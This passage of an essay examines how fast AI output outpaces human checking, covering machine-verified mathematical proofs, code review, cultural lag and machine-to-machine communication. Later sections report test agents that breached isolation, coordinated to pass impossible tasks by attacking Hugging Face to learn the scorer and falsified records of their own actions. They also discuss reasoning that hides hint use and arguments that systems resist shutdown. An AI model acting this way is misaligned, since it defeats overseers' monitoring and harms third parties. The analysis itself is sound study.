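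The company was also unusual in paying for AI tools without limits on their use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of 224 organisations that develop AI, reports more mixed results. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of them were already skipping review.

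Studies also disagree on how closely people check AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those from humans.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in one day

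A new mathematical proof may take an expert months to read, whereas a programmer can check software fairly quickly by running it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed a fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some very ambitious claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question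 about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

OpenAI supplied some of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have such a version. A company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

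The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, some of which had faulty proofs or unclear assumptions. These 17 make up about 2 per cent of the 722 manuscripts, but the company found them itself within a day, and the true share of faulty manuscripts may be much higher.

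A formal proof may still leave mathematicians unsure whether a result is new or important. Outsiders also lacked some of the information they needed to judge how an unreleased OpenAI model had produced its mathematical results. The advisory panel OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to disclose their models, prompts and computing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI estimated the computing but did not publish the prompts or name the model, and the panel has not endorsed the results.

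Some of the papers were also hard to read, at least in one reader's experience. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article from The Conversation whose author described a senior colleague's attempt to read one on a problem that had interested him for years. The colleague found the text so unclear that as a journal referee he would have rejected it at once. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected to the whole approach, in which people start checking the machine-written texts only after they are public.

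A single release is not enough evidence that the backlog will keep growing, because mathematicians might clear it in a few years if nothing else arrived. But more results soon followed. One of the October manuscripts claimed to rule out certain exceptions to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and a proof of the whole hypothesis appeared within seven weeks.

### The Riemann hypothesis

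The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of the zeros lie at the negative even numbers, and Riemann conjectured that all the others are complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Instead of a conventional paper, he released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. (Reports that a written version would run to 250,000 pages were based on a joke, for which he later apologised.)

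Nobody could read that much code, but a computer could check it. Lean has two main parts. The large one translates what a person or machine has written, shortcuts included, into very simple logical steps. The small one, the kernel, checks each step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* likens the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business. Kernels can have bugs, so programmers have written several in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

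The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof one day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four conditions that they had confirmed:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
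3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared the two.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, including two with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Others repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rebuilt the proof on a computer with no network connection and got an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.

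People took longer to understand the proof. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. In remarks quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he admitted presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. In early December, International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) attributed the same view to James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist.

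People have been catching up quickly, though. By 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and had made a more readable version of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both passed independent checks. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it does not fully prove thirteen of the statements its argument rests on. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that neither has had a full independent human review. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note explaining the core of the argument.

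The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* notes that the institute's rules require publication in a refereed journal and two years of scrutiny.

Checking the proof took a day, and two weeks later people still understood it only in part. That is a very short delay for a problem that had been open for 167 years, and AI helped to shorten it. The delay was also harmless, because nobody had to act on the theorem before understanding it. Wiener's bottle factory, by contrast, kept producing while its owner found out what had gone wrong.

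### Whether a machine's check is enough

Understanding a proof may seem unnecessary if a computer can establish that it is correct. Human checking is also less reliable than people tend to think. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and were still only 99 per cent sure it was correct. In 2003 Hales started a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014.

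AI has made this kind of work much faster. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it. He also says AI took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a task the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years on. The start-up Axiom Math says its agents translated a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of checked code (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). In fields like this, it may be far too pessimistic to assume that checking capacity doubles only once a year. If it doubled every four months, as output does in the model, people could go on checking everything.

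This only works if someone can state exactly what the machine has to prove. The Riemann hypothesis takes up one line in Mathlib, and people had agreed on that line beforehand. The statement caused more trouble for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution in September. According to de Moura's interviewer, Lean guarantees the logic of the proof, but mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question.

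Outside mathematics, people often cannot state exactly what they want to prove. Researchers in France use formal verification to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. They can prove that a program follows the rules it was given, but not that the rules are fair or match what parliament intended. Nobody has a formal definition of a safe medicine or a good school. Machine-checked proofs can therefore handle checking, which is one part of mastering a technology, in fields where people can specify precisely what they want. People still have to understand a proof to adapt it to a new problem, and understand a program to decide what it ought to do.

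Arguably, nobody has ever understood a whole modern technology. In his essay *I, Pencil* (1958), the American writer Leonard Read argued that nobody knows how to make even a pencil alone, because it takes loggers, graphite miners, lacquer makers and many others.

But mastery is collective. Somebody understands each step of making a pencil, so a manufacturer with a problem can call them. For much of the Riemann proof, no such person existed when the computers accepted it. A company whose agents write 90 per cent of its code changes may likewise own code that no employee has read.

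### Why laws and customs lag behind

A society may take decades to adapt to a technology, even one that experts understand. The American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from the customs, laws and beliefs with which people adapt to it. Material culture usually changes first, and the two fit badly until the customs, laws and beliefs catch up.

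One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machines injured American workers for decades while courts still applied rules from an age of small workshops, under which a worker usually had to show that the employer was at fault. States did not begin to pass effective laws that compensated injured workers regardless of fault until around 1910. That lag eventually ended. Lags would add up to a singularity only if new ones opened faster than people could close the old ones.

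In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is difficult for governments to act early. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which oil refiners and car makers had designed their products around. He advised preferring technologies and policies that people can still correct if they turn out badly.

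Legal scholars speak of a "pacing problem" when technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with duties for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original draft had not addressed. The act entered into force in August 2024, and most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026.

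But the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline. As the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

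The European Union ran into both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. It started writing rules before it could foresee which systems would matter most, and by the time it knew more, companies were already using them widely. But the delay was also a political choice, at a time when many companies were asking for lighter rules, so it doesn't show how fast the EU could have acted. The same amending law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, which suggests that legislators can act faster when a harm is narrow and obvious. In the meantime, older laws on discrimination and data protection cover many high-risk systems.

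### Whether institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow institutions limit the technology itself. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Methods can improve quickly, but adoption takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety rules slow adoption further.

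If they are right, this is a serious problem for the idea of a singularity. The backlog described at the start is the gap between the technology *in use* and the part of it that people have mastered. A hospital that waits to use a diagnostic program until its doctors know how to handle it does not add to that backlog. Better methods would still pile up in laboratories, but people would not have to live with them until they were ready.

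The software company's experience supports part of this argument. Its developers had as much AI as they wanted and still needed ten months to double their output. When they adopted AI, their gains were about 12 per cent in old code and about 44 per cent in newer code. He and his colleagues compare this with the computers that businesses bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only after a delay and alongside new skills and ways of working.

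The code review case suggests the opposite. When human reviewers became the bottleneck, the company didn't wait for them but let software do more of the reviewing, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically. The company set the pace of adoption, but its own reviewers could not keep up. People can adopt a technology long before they have mastered it, as they did with leaded petrol.

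Institutions also can't hold back a technology if its makers don't need their permission. A regulator has to approve a new medicine before doctors can prescribe it, but OpenAI could publish 722 manuscripts without asking any journal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents and misuse, and they recommend making society better able to withstand and recover from them. Their argument is most convincing for fields such as medicine, where someone can refuse a new technology until it has been tested, and weaker for software, where the developer can often decide alone how much checking the code needs.

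## How fast machines can learn and communicate

How far people fall behind depends partly on how fast machines work, which can mean three things. A machine may think faster than a person, finishing the same reasoning sooner. It may learn faster, gaining more skill or knowledge in a day. Or it may share what it has learned faster, so that other machines soon have it too. A machine may have one of these advantages without the others. A chess program from the 1990s works through possible moves far faster than a grandmaster, but it learns nothing from its games and can't share them with other programs.

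### Thinking and talking

A machine's speed factor is how many times faster than a person it does a given piece of thinking. If a translator needs an hour for a letter and a machine needs a minute, the speed factor is 60. The factor varies a great deal between tasks. It is 1 for waiting until bread dough has risen, because thinking faster doesn't make the dough rise sooner. AI reportedly spent 11 days on the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem instead of the planned five years, which gives a speed factor of about 166, though many copies of a model can share such a job.

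Human thinking is surprisingly slow by the measures engineers use for machines. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, an expert typist writes two words a second, at about five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, because someone who has read the text so far can guess much of what comes next. The typist's rate is therefore

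2 words per second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second

People take in information slowly even when they barely have to move. In one record-breaking attempt at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits a second.

The estimate counts only differences that affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing another key changes the text, while pressing the same key harder doesn't, so only the first adds information. Some neuroscientists think this leaves out too much. Britton Sauerbrei, for example, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious control of the body, such as the adjustments that keep a person upright. *Where Should Language Sit in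 a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also calls the figure contested, and puts the step-by-step part of human thinking at tens of bits per second. The dispute matters less for communication, since nobody can put all those adjustments into words.

Speech has a similar limit. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* gives a range of 5 to 8 bits per syllable. To reach 39 bits per second, a speaker needs about eight syllables a second in a language with 5 bits per syllable, and about five in a language with 8.

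Language models write in word-pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. In English they average about four characters. Large models companies offer to the public typically produce 50 to 200 word-pieces a second. In February 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs on specialised chips, produced more than 1,000 a second. If each character carries 1 bit, as for the typist, a word-piece carries 4 bits. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives 1 to 1.5 bits per letter, or 4 to 6 bits per word-piece.

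| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits (world record) | about 5 |
| Typing English | about 10 |
| Following a talk in English | about 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | about 39 |
| Language model writing 100 word-pieces per second | 400–600 |
| Language model writing 1,000 word-pieces per second | 4,000–6,000 |

The table's rates for speaking and listening come from different measures, which is why people appear to speak three times as fast as they can listen. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it, whereas the figure of 1 bit per character allows for everything a reader can predict from the whole text so far. A model that writes 400 bits per second should therefore be compared with the listener's 13, which makes the model about 30 times as fast. Counting words gives nearly the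 same ratio, since the model writes about 4,500 words a minute and a comfortable speed for a talk is 160.

A human reader can't make use of this speed, because people take in 28 to 45 bits per second and understand less when they try to read faster. Another language model can keep up easily, since models read text much faster than they write it. Machines therefore gain most from their speed when they communicate with one another.

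### Learning from more examples

A language model learns by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds to text. Meta trained Llama 3, a model from 2024, on about 15 trillion word-pieces, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 84,000 years to read that much text, but Meta's computers took months.

People learn much more from each word than language models do. According to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as many. A machine that learns little from each example can still learn in a short time if it has enough examples. There are enough for everyday English, but not for a rare disease with forty known patients.

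### Hinton's argument about identical copies

Turing imagined machines that would sharpen their wits by conversing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, describes a way for machines to share what they learn without any conversation. The argument in Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, runs as follows:

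1. A digital model is separate from the hardware it runs on, so a developer can run thousands of identical copies, all with the same weights.
2. Each copy studies different material and works out how its weights should change.
3. The copies send one another these changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average. All the copies are identical again, and each has learned from material that only one of them saw.

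Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. One copy calculates from its material that the weight should rise by 0.04, and the other calculates a rise of 0.02 from its own. Both copies then raise the weight by the average, 0.03, to 0.53. They average the changes to every other weight in the same way.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because each brain is wired differently. A connection in a teacher's brain has no exact counterpart in a pupil's, so the pupil couldn't use its strength even if someone measured it. People have to pass on knowledge through what they say and do, and the pupil has to work out how to produce similar results with a different brain. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". A person's knowledge is also lost when they die, whereas a model whose weights are in storage can survive the loss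 of all the hardware it runs on.

He concludes that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The figure is plausible as a measure of how much material they process. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 30 billion bits. Llama 3's training text contained about 60 trillion bits, assuming 4 bits per word-piece. That is 2,000 times as many, though the model did not retain all of it.

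In 2025 Hinton made the much bolder claim that digital minds are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", according to the abstract in University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. An interview excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* suggests how he gets such numbers. He says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they merge what they have learned.

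A model with a trillion weights takes up a trillion bits if each weight is stored as one bit. A person speaking at 39 bits per second would need about 810 years without a break to pass on that much information. A fast data-centre link, which carries 400 billion bits per second, would need 2.5 seconds. By this measure, machines communicate about ten billion times as fast as people. Developers often use 16 bits per weight, which would make both times 16 times longer but leave the ratio unchanged.

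### What the trillion bits contain

The comparison greatly exaggerates how much knowledge the copies exchange. Suppose each of 10,000 copies reads a different book of 100,000 words. Measured the same way as the typist's output, each book contains about 500,000 bits, which is the most a copy can learn from it. But each copy still sends a trillion bits, or two million for every bit in the book.

Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) trained models for images, speech and text on many machines at once, and concluded in *Deep Gradient Compression* that 99.9 per cent of the data the machines exchanged was redundant. If the same were true of a model with a trillion weights, its copies would need to send only a billion bits, which a person could speak in about ten months.

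The remaining advantage comes from reading in parallel. After merging, each copy has learned from 10,000 books in the time it took to read one. A person listening to all of them at 160 words a minute would need about 12 years without a break. But averaging divides each copy's changes by 10,000, so something that only one copy came across may barely affect the merged model. Hinton's comparison of the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns is therefore also an overstatement. Developers can partly make up for this dilution by using larger changes or repeating the material.

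The OhmyNews opinion column *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") raises further doubts by pointing out that chatbots do not change their weights while they talk to people. A chatbot that seems to have learned something from a conversation is usually using a saved record of it, and its developer does nearly all the training before release. This fairly describes most current products, so copies of a chatbot do not instantly learn from one another's users. But Hinton's method works during training, and developers routinely use a version of it to train large models on thousands of chips.

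The column also discusses conflicting changes. If one copy's material raises a weight and another's lowers it, the changes partly cancel out when the copies merge. This causes little trouble if the copies merge often, because they haven't had time to grow apart. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained eight copies of a language model separately for 500 steps between merges, and the merged model was as good as one whose copies had merged at every step. This doesn't show that a company could merge a copy that had spent a year on tax law with one that had spent a year on protein chemistry.

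Averaging weights also requires copies of the same network, because a weight has meaning only in relation to the network's other weights. Averaging the weights of two companies' models would produce nonsense. Different models have to learn from each other's outputs, as people do. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which Hinton co-wrote, describes a way to do this, called distillation. Suppose a large model gives a handwritten 2 a 90 per cent probability of being a 2, 9 per cent of being a 3 and 1 per cent of being a 7. A small model trained to give the same probabilities learns which 2s look like 3s as well as which digit is correct. Distillation transfers more detail than an ordinary school lesson, but the small model still needs many examples.

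Fast communication helps machines less with skills that depend on trials in the real world. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, used between 6 and 14 robot arms, which made more than 800,000 attempts to pick up objects over about two months. A single network learned from all the attempts, which would have taken one arm a year or more. But each grasp still took as long as a robot arm takes to move. Some trials can't be shortened by adding machines. If a drug's side effects appear after five years, a thousand laboratories that share their results instantly must still wait five years to see them.

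### Communication without words

Matching copies could also communicate without words, by sending each other their internal representations. These are the long lists of numbers that a language model makes from each word-piece it reads and uses to work out what comes next. To write, the model has to choose one word-piece at a time from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Each choice carries at most 17 bits, while a list of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits. Much of the difference may be useless detail, but a word-piece can't carry everything the model has worked out, such as the fact that it nearly chose a different word.

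In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Yang and colleagues tested what happens when models exchange these representations directly. Several agents based on the same model worked on a problem in turn. One made a plan, another criticised it, another refined it and the last gave an answer. Instead of writing to one another in text, as such agents ordinarily do, each passed on its working memory, a store of internal representations. On nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, this was about four times as fast as using text and up to 14.6 per cent more accurate.

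The agents could use one another's memory because they ran on the same model. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected different models by training a small network to translate one model's memory into a form the other could use. On multiple-choice tests, this was about twice as fast as exchanging text and 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate. However, each pair of models needs its own trained translator.

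These gains are fairly modest, because agents that stop writing to each other save the time it takes to write but still have to solve the problem. Both teams used small models, so their results may not apply to the largest ones.

Venkatesh Rao expects machines to stop using human language almost entirely when they communicate with each other. In his 2023 Ribbonfarm essay *Life After Language*, he argues that they have no good reason to use it and will keep it as a "last-mile" language for dealing with people. A reader, Brian Slesinsky, replied with reasons why machines might keep using English anyway. They already have plenty of English to learn from, and companies don't need to agree on a new standard. A model can read what earlier versions wrote and leave messages for later ones. English records also make faults easier to find, and a company may have to produce them in court. The experiments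 support parts of both arguments. Communicating in text is slower and somewhat less accurate, but replacing it is much easier among copies of one model than among models from different companies, where Slesinsky's reasons are strongest.

If machines stopped using text, people would lose one of the easiest ways to check them. Today an engineer can read a conversation between two agents and notice that one has misunderstood its instructions or is planning to cheat. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that developers could lose this check if models reasoned in internal representations. Researchers can extract some information from such representations, but they can't read them as they read text. People would have to rely more on checking results, which are often available only after the machine has acted.

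Text gives only a partial account of what a model does, however. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models questions and hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time. Readable text can therefore mislead people who trust it too much, but it can still reveal a great deal. In July 2026 people used it to find out what a large group of agents had been doing.

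### The July 2026 message board

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing its models' hacking skills, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), more than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly five working weeks to read them.

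Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible, and they used the board to look for a way to pass anyway. They asked questions, shared what they had found and divided up the work. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts on to other agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had assignments that came from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. The group also developed its own vocabulary. An agent was "poisoned" if it had already seen an answer in a way it thought would disqualify it, and words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" helped agents avoid interfering with one another. They still sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

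The agents' search led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of those active on the board during the attack.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group of agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. One reason is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. This is strong evidence that agents can learn from one another on a large scale, though it comes from a single incident, and nobody ran the same agents without the board for comparison.

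The investigators could reconstruct these events because the agents wrote in something close to English. Many messages were long strings of capitalised words and code names, but people could decipher them. However, the agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators checked contained small falsifications. If the agents had exchanged internal representations instead of text, the investigators would have had to infer the plans mostly from the damage.

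### Many messages and little influence on Moltbook

A group of agents can also exchange huge numbers of messages without learning much. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was designed for AI agents to post on while people watched. Within days it claimed to have about 1.5 million agents, although the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them. The press paid a lot of attention to posts that seemed to show the agents founding religions or complaining about people.

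*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (David Holtz, 2026) found that more than 93 per cent of comments in Moltbook's first few days received no reply. About a third of the messages were exact copies of others.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Li, Li and Zhou examined whether Moltbook's agents influenced one another. They measured how the content of posts changed over time and whether agents adapted to those they interacted with. Individual agents mostly kept writing as they had before, whoever they had been talking to, so although the site's average content soon stabilized, this probably wasn't the beginning of a common culture. No agent had a lasting influence over the others, which the researchers attributed partly to the lack of a shared memory.

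The study measured what agents wrote, so it could have missed some learning. An agent might pick up a useful programming trick from another and go on posting about the same subjects in the same style. Owners also tell their agents how to behave, which may stop agents from adapting even if they are able to.

The July agents had much better conditions for learning from one another. Many of them faced the same problem, and they could try a suggestion and report whether it had worked. These reports stayed on the board for agents that arrived later. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder received a collection of the founder's research and could continue from there. On Moltbook, an agent that read a thousand posts about consciousness had no similar way to find out which were right.

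The July agents, however, shared what they learned through messages and files, not by Hinton's method. Tests do not normally change a model's weights, so an agent that joined the board had to read what the others had written. Another copy of the same model could not use what they had learned without access to the messages and files. To make that knowledge part of the model itself, OpenAI would have had to train the model on those records.

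## Why machines and their builders might not slow down

Even very fast machines have to wait when a person holds the password, signs the contract or decides what to do next. Whether they would keep waiting depends on what would be lost through the delay, whether the machines would try to avoid it, and whether the people in charge of them would accept it. Calling machines "unwilling to slow down" fails to separate these questions. For example, a taxi waiting outside a shop with its meter running costs the passenger money every minute, but the car has no wish to drive off, and the passenger decides how long it stays.

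### The cost of waiting

At a speed factor of 1,000, a machine could do about 42 days of thinking during a one-hour meeting. If it sends a manager a question at five in the afternoon and gets an answer at nine the next morning, it could do almost two years of thinking in between.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, illustrates this kind of mismatch by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits struggle to get him to act in time to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down, though the trees do march in the end. The hobbits put up with the delay because they need the trees' strength. Fast machines would have a similar reason to wait for people as long as people controlled something the machines needed.

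A formula from computer engineering gives the cost of waiting for a whole project. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a job that they can share. The same reasoning applies to work that people and machines do together:

speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Here s is the machine's speed factor, and h is the share of the work that still happens at human speed, measured by how long the work would take people.

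| Share of work at human speed | Speed-up if s = 100 | Speed-up if s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 | about 2 |
| 10% | about 9 | about 10 |
| 1% | about 50 | about 91 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a project would take people 100 hours, including 10 hours of meetings and approvals. A machine that works 100 times as fast does the other 90 hours in 54 minutes. The project now takes 10.9 hours, and the machine spends 92 per cent of that time waiting. A machine ten times as fast would save only another 49 minutes. Cutting the human part from ten hours to one, and giving the rest to the original machine, would save almost nine hours. As machines get faster, a company gains less from improving them further and relatively more from taking people out of the process. The software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up was responding to this pressure when it began to approve some code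 changes automatically.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a machine can work on other projects while it waits. If twelve people each ran a project like this one, a single machine could work on all twelve and would almost never be idle, though each project would still take about 11 hours. An insurer processing claims could easily accept that delay, but a bank whose computers are under attack could not, because the attackers may have finished before anyone approves a defence.

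Even if machines have no tendency to hurry, a company can profit by dropping an approval that is worth waiting for. Suppose an approval costs the company £1,000 in lost time and removes a 1-in-500 chance of an accident that would do £1 million of damage. On average the approval prevents £2,000 of damage, so it should stay. But if customers and neighbours would bear three quarters of the damage, the approval saves the company only £500, and the company makes money by dropping it.

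### Minds that run at different speeds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a future economy run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains. An em thinks as the original person did, but its owner can make it think faster by paying for more hardware. Hanson expected a typical em to run about 1,000 times as fast as a person.

Ems that run at the same speed can talk normally. But when an em running at 1,000 times human speed listens to someone at human speed, a 15-second sentence lasts more than four hours by the em's own clock. Hanson therefore expected ems to spend most of their time with others of similar speed, and groups at different speeds to drift apart. Distance also matters more to fast minds. A signal takes about 0.07 seconds to cross the Atlantic and return, which nobody notices on the telephone. The same em would experience that delay as 70 seconds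 for each reply, so fast ems have a reason to live in the same city.

In this account, the groups separate because talking to a slow mind takes longer than talking to a fast one, and small differences in whom people talk to can add up to different customs. Nobody has to refuse to wait or dislike anybody else. Still, Hanson's ems can bridge the gap by changing speed, which human brains can't do. A slow em can speed up for a meeting, and a manager can run faster than the workers to keep up with all of them.

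Ems also inherit human feelings, so they would get bored and lonely during a spoken sentence that seemed to them to last four hours. Current AI systems are not copies of anyone's brain, and there is little reason to assume they need company. But Hanson's argument about waiting time still applies to them. If an agent can get an answer from another agent in a second and from a person in a day, whoever designs the work will send most questions to the other agent.

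### Whether machines would try to avoid delay

A stronger claim is that machines would themselves act to avoid waiting, whatever their builders wanted. The usual argument for it comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, because a robot that is off wins no games. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called the general idea "instrumental convergence": systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Applied to delay, the reasoning goes like this:

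1. A system chooses the action that it expects to do most for its goal.
2. While it waits, it makes no progress, and in the meantime someone may switch it off, change its goal or use up something it needs.
3. Unless it gains something from waiting, it therefore does better to carry on.
4. This is true of almost any goal, so nobody has to build impatience into the system.

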